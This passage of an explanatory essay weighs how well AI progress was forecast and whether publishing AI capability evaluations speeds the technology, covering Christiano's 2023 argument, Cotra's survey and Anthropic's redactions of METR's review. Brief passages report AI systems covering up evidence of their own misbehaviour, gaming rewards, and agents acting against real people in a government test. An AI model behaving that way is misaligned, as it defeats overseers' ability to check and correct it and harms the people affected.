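There are also few independent results. Only four of the 2022 tournament's resolved questions concerned AI's performance, and Todd made five LEAP forecasts, three of which fell within the range he had given. A single advance, reasoning training, raised scores in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, so a forecaster who did not foresee it would get questions about all three wrong.

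The people who did the scoring had also made forecasts. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario. Their choices affect the grade. Averaging by category puts progress at 58% to 66% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, while taking the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on METR's time horizon is at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against the curve they meant to publish, but 66% against the one in their original graph, which contained an error. They chose the lower overall figure as their headline and published every prediction in a spreadsheet so that anyone can regrade them.

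Benchmarks may also be the wrong thing to forecast. Naam's comparison of scores with agents' work inside AI companies suggests that scores are well ahead of usefulness. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Revenue is evidence against that view, because customers paid almost twice as much in 2025 as even the optimists expected. But it doesn't refute the view, since companies may pay for tools they hope will be useful later.

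A good record of forecasting next year's scores is also weak evidence that a forecaster is right on the larger questions. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

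Nardo argues that the best technical forecasters succeeded by taking steady trends seriously even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction. That method can't predict whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whom voters will blame if jobs disappear.

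## Should information about AI capabilities be spread if it may speed up the technology?

Officials can use a published test to learn how capable the latest models are, but investors can also use it to decide which companies to fund, and engineers to decide what to fix next. In 2023 many researchers who feared advanced AI therefore thought that measuring and publicising what models could do might make things worse.

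Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, argued the opposite that July, after the centre's evaluation team asked him to write down his view. That team became an independent nonprofit, METR, in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. His argument is therefore close to the original argument for producing METR's chart of time horizons, which investors now study.

### Christiano's case for sharing

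Christiano was mainly concerned with agents, meaning language models inside programs that let them plan, use tools and work through many steps. He wanted evaluators to publish their tasks, the agents' results and a frank account of what the agents did well and badly. He was also willing to share details of an agent's design if readers needed them to understand the results, even if those details slightly improved on the best existing agents. His own centre's team was more cautious. It had recently described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts or the design of its agents, and he thought it should eventually release much more.

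Christiano argued that better understanding would reduce risk in several ways. A company that underestimates its model will protect it too lightly, since the right level of security depends on what a thief could do with the stolen model. Even a careful company can make mistakes if it wrongly believes that its model can't tell a test from real use. Officials respond to dangerous abilities, but they have to learn about them from tests unless an accident makes the abilities obvious. Clear evidence also makes reckless policies harder to defend. Christiano expected better understanding to matter most over the following few years, when he thought most of the danger would come from people being taken by surprise.

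He thought published tests would speed up AI only a little. People who work with models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so a legislator learns much more from a published test than an engineer does. The companies most eager to build bigger models were already short of chips, money and trained staff, so more excitement couldn't speed them up much. People also tend to discover useful ideas without the help of published tests. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the idea before they trained it.

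Christiano guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. He called the ratio a wild guess. By that ratio, if sharing cut the risk by 20%, acceleration would add back 2 to 4%. But if better understanding helped only a tenth as much as he thought, the benefits would be only 0.5 to 1 times the harm. His case therefore depends mostly on the value of understanding, which nobody has measured.

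### The overhang

Christiano also doubted that faster progress on agents would do much harm. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and far less on turning them into agents. If agents turned out to be important, this would leave an "overhang" of easy improvements that companies would suddenly make once they had a reason to. Making some of them early would speed up AI in 2023 but leave fewer for later, when the models would be more dangerous.

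His argument comes down to two numbers. Suppose that speeding up progress by one day now gives back c days later, and that a later day is worth v times as much as a day now because people can prepare better when they can study powerful systems directly. The net effect, measured in today's days, is cv − 1:

| Days given back later (c) | If a later day is worth the same (v = 1) | Twice as much (v = 2) | Four times as much (v = 4) |
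|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano's best guesses for technical safety research were 0.5 for c and about 2 for v, values at which the two effects cancel. He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable for c, a range wide enough to make spreading the information clearly bad or clearly good. He thought v was higher for policy, where a day in 2023 seemed to him worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

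The argument works only for parts of AI that investors have neglected. Speeding up everything by a day brings everything forward by a day, so c must average zero across all kinds of progress. Christiano thought it was above zero for software and well below zero for chips. As an illustration, he imagined that people had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more computers of worse quality. He thought this would have made the world safer, since the next few steps up in scale would have been ruinously expensive.

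Agents are no longer neglected. Anthropic and OpenAI earn much of their money from coding agents and use them throughout their own research. By Christiano's reasoning, c has therefore probably fallen since 2023 and may now be negative. If c were −0.2 and v were 2, each day of acceleration would be equivalent to losing 1.4 days.

Two objections that readers raised to Christiano's argument at the time have also gained force. One reader pointed out that work on agents builds experience, which would let companies make use of the next, stronger model faster. Another noted that the calculation assumes there is a "later", so it fails if the next big jump in capability could itself be catastrophic. Christiano had considered the related point that AI would eventually do much of the research. He thought this made later time more valuable but also harder to win back, and that the two effects roughly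 cancelled out.

In 2026, the overhang gives little reason to be relaxed about speeding up agents. But Christiano's case for sharing information doesn't depend on the overhang, as he agreed when a reader pointed this out. Someone can think all acceleration is harmful and still think the benefits of understanding outweigh that harm.

### What he got right and wrong

Christiano's clearest mistake was about how companies would build agents. He thought agents would mostly imitate the steps a person takes, and that this made them unusually safe because people could follow and check each step. He expected end-to-end training, in which a company rewards the whole agent for the right final result, to improve performance marginally at most. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that companies would do more of this training, that it would matter a great deal, and that it was among the worst ways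 to build agents if people wanted to control them.

Habryka was right about what companies would do. Reasoning models, which learn in much this way, drove the industry's faster progress from 2024. By December 2025, a supply chain of companies was building environments where models practice using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel, as Dwarkesh Patel describes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). But Christiano correctly expected a growing gap between the answers a model gives instantly and those it reaches by reasoning at length or using tools.

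His hope that agents would be unusually safe has held up less well. In 2023 he thought they might become as useful as people before they started seriously gaming their rewards. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and the agents that acted against real people during a British government test were also of the kind that companies now build. This removes a reason for thinking that the side effects of publishing test results would be harmless, though it doesn't show that publishing them was a mistake.

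Events have partly supported his view of policy. Governments did respond to dangerous capabilities in 2026, but only after Claude Mythos Preview had demonstrated them. Published test results seem to have mattered mainly for judging whether the demonstration was real.

His claim that outsiders learn more than insiders also looks sound. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's November review of Anthropic led many people to expect faster progress. Their reaction surprised him, because staff at the AI companies had been saying the same thing for months. Engineers there had little to learn from the headline figure.

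A reader who otherwise agreed with Christiano worried early on that if his centre published its test results, companies would compete for the best score. The reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The centre's team replied that it had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. METR now gives every model its own point on a chart, and companies compete for the highest one, as the reader had feared. Nobody has estimated how much investment or extra effort that competition has caused.

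### Cotra's survey

Soon after Christiano published his argument, his wife, Ajeya Cotra, weighed a similar one in deciding whether to fund better tests of what language models could do in the real world. She worked at Open Philanthropy at the time and wanted to fund the research. She expected it to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought it would do more good than harm by convincing people that little time was left, if that was true, and by making it possible to tie safety precautions to measured capabilities.

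If several people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them will tend to take it, even if the rest think it unwise. To guard against this, Cotra asked 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risk from AI whether the funding would do more good than harm. She had tried to include companies, universities, policy organisations and known sceptics. Thirty replied:

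| Overall view of the funding | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. But the support was less enthusiastic than the table suggests. When Cotra asked for their first instinct, only 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn.

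The survey also had flaws that recalculating the results can't correct. Cotra chose whom to ask, the answers weren't anonymous, and her email began by saying that she wanted to launch the programme. A critic pointed out that she was known to have a lot of influence over funding in the field, so some people may have hesitated to tell her that her plan was harmful. She did bar her husband's evaluation team from applying for the money. The survey is decent evidence that most specialists didn't want to stop this kind of work, but weak evidence of how strongly they believed in it.

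The most searching objection came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. He answered "no idea", accepting that people probably need to see what AI can do but worrying that tests might miss the real dangers and falsely reassure people. Above all, he saw no workable plan for what to do once a test revealed a dangerous ability. He expected companies either to carry on regardless or to realise how much trouble they were in and slow down drastically. If so, he would rather people worked immediately on hard limits, with tests to check that companies respected them.

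Three years later, companies have partly answered Soares's objection with policies that tie precautions to capability thresholds, and Anthropic's includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. But those policies haven't shown that a company will stop when it reaches a threshold. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning line by mid-July, and development continued. Christiano's estimate of the benefits assumes that people who understand the danger will act on it. If they don't, better tests will have the downsides he counted and few of the benefits.

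Habryka was torn at first but leaned in favour of spreading the information. He was comfortable with small experiments costing under $1 million, but not with a $5 million training run that taught a leading model to act in many kinds of game, because that would produce a more capable agent as well as a measurement. He generally wanted AI to slow down and didn't believe that people alive now were especially well placed to handle it, but he also wanted them to speak openly about the danger.

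### Building advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had clearly supported Cotra's plan, later went much further in arguing for openness. He had once believed that a company that announced a breakthrough would make its rivals race harder. By 2025 he thought they would race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced, so secrecy would mostly keep the public uninformed. He argued that China's government would find out anyway, and compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, which hid its work on the first atomic bomb from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

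Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their most relevant internal measurements and to let employees talk about how the company uses its models. He also proposed giving at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to models still in internal use, so they could look for dangerous behaviour.

A critic replied that these measures would leak a lot of information. Rivals would learn which lines of research were working, find it easier to raise very large sums, and be able to train their own models on the better model's outputs. American companies are also less likely than the Soviet Union was to have spies in a rival's laboratories, so they might learn things from a publication that they couldn't find out otherwise.

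Kokotajlo's defenders responded that insiders and investors already know roughly what is going on, while outsiders can dismiss every warning as hype because they lack a credible source. They also argued that a rule for the whole industry would work differently from a single company's decision to publish. If every company had to publish the same figures, none would fall behind its rivals by complying. A rule could still shrink the leader's advantage, and a company with a narrower lead may feel it has less room for caution. The importance of this concern depends on whether leading companies would use a longer lead to work on safety, and there is no good evidence either way.

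The critic added that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones. Openness tends to send it the other way, since a company that takes risks seriously is more likely both to publish and to guard its secrets well. The critic was still broadly sympathetic to Kokotajlo, and put the chance that public pressure would make companies spend less on safety at between 2% and 20%.

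### Anthropic's redactions

On November 5, 2026, METR published its review of Anthropic, with most of the best evidence redacted by the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions the same day in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this would make METR's work harder for others to check. But he said that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called the decision a trade-off and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

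The safety argument may be more than an excuse. If a few techniques are accelerating AI research, and each company that adopts them also speeds up, publishing them could do more harm than sharing anything Christiano had in mind. He wanted to share test results and the accompanying small design details, from a field where people kept rediscovering the same ideas, whereas McCandlish was protecting an account of how a leading company had become twice as fast.

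But a company protecting its commercial interests would make the same redactions, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular cut. Some of the missing items also don't sound like instructions for building better AI. METR's list of what it had to leave out includes estimates of algorithmic progress, and a single figure for how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become would tell rivals that the gain was possible but not how to achieve it. However, METR says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information, so such a figure may give away more than it seems to.

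METR complains that the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. The problem is worse because much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how it fits together. Readers can reasonably accept an auditor's summary of clear evidence, but other experts might interpret ambiguous evidence differently, and here they can't see it.

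The redactions make one disagreement harder to settle. METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it but leave open how much came from AI. The answer affects how long the new pace is likely to last. METR's full analysis estimated how much of the acceleration came from computing power, data and better algorithms, but the public version omits most of the supporting evidence, so the economists can't check their account against it.

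Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it will soon double its pace of progress. He argues that transparency should be the most basic safety policy in AI. He wants companies to compete to publish more, and says OpenAI is currently ahead. OpenAI has released more detailed figures on how well its agents work, but it hasn't explained how it achieved its gains either, so its example doesn't show that Anthropic could safely have published everything METR saw.

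Redaction on this scale is new for METR. Lucas Sato of METR said in 2025 that OpenAI's cuts to METR's report on GPT-5 covered details such as the wording of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and did not change the report's conclusions or tone. That report assessed whether one finished model was dangerous, whereas a study of why a company is getting faster has to examine how it does its research, which is what every AI company most wants to hide.

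### Results and methods

Much of the argument becomes easier to settle once we separate results from methods. A result says how good a model is, or how quickly models are improving. A method says how the company got there. Some disclosures reveal a lot about the pace and very little about the cause:

| Disclosure | What outsiders learn about the pace | What rivals could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and dates for unreleased models | How fast the best models are improving, without waiting for a release | That such scores are possible |
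| Agents' success rates on real research tasks, by length | Whether benchmark gains carry over to actual work | Which tasks are worth giving to agents |
| Pretraining loss over several years | How quickly the base models are getting better | That large gains are still available |
| Total training compute | How much of the progress came from better algorithms | How efficient training can be |
| A breakdown of what caused a speed-up | Whether the new pace is likely to last | Where to put their own effort |
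| A description of a new training technique | Very little on its own | How to copy it |

Companies have already published examples of the first four, so they evidently consider the drawbacks acceptable. Anthropic has done so even for a model it did not release. Its August Risk Report gave scores on a test of how well models can stand in for its researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Outsiders therefore learned how capable the model was without being able to use it. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 partly because releasing it would speed up others, though it could also have been too dangerous or too specialised to sell.

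A figure can also be safe to publish but of little use to outsiders. The Decoder reports that Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. Outsiders could not work out the company's pace of progress from this estimate, even though publishing it would not help a rival build a better model.

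The best argument against treating results as harmless is that they can still speed up rivals. In a later discussion among safety researchers, one participant argued that a published benchmark, or a striking score on one, pushes the field forward more than the details of the agent that achieved the score. The participant cited the Japanese company Sakana AI, whose system for writing research papers, they said, mattered less for its design than for convincing people that language models could do science at all.

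OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is probably a stronger example. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that the model did better the longer it reasoned, but kept the training method secret. Four months later China's DeepSeek released its own reasoning model and a paper explaining how the company had trained it. Others may already have been working on the idea, but OpenAI's scores gave every company a good reason to try it.

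A company usually gives that kind of signal when it first shows that something works. Later results in a published trend give rivals much less new information, because they already know the approach works, while a legislator may still not have heard of it. Routine figures on the pace of progress, published every few months in the same form, should therefore inform outsiders a good deal while speeding up competitors only slightly. Christiano's ratio of benefits to harms seems more believable for these figures than for design details.

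The hard cases are in the fifth row of the table. To judge whether progress will continue at its present speed, outsiders need to know what is causing it, but the more precisely a company explains the cause, the more it helps competitors. METR ran into this problem well before November. In its May review, it asked Anthropic to report evidence that could signal progress before the finished models appear. Such evidence is likely to come from inside the research process, and evidence from there is also the most useful to a rival.

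Companies could publish this kind of breakdown in broad shares, such as how much of a speed-up came from computing power and how much from algorithms, and give the details only to evaluators. METR's own team didn't fully agree on what it saw, so giving a second group the same access would help the public judge how much the conclusion depends on who reads the evidence. But each additional evaluator is another place secrets could leak from. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later systematically probed METR's computer systems, though METR believes they didn't reach anything sensitive.
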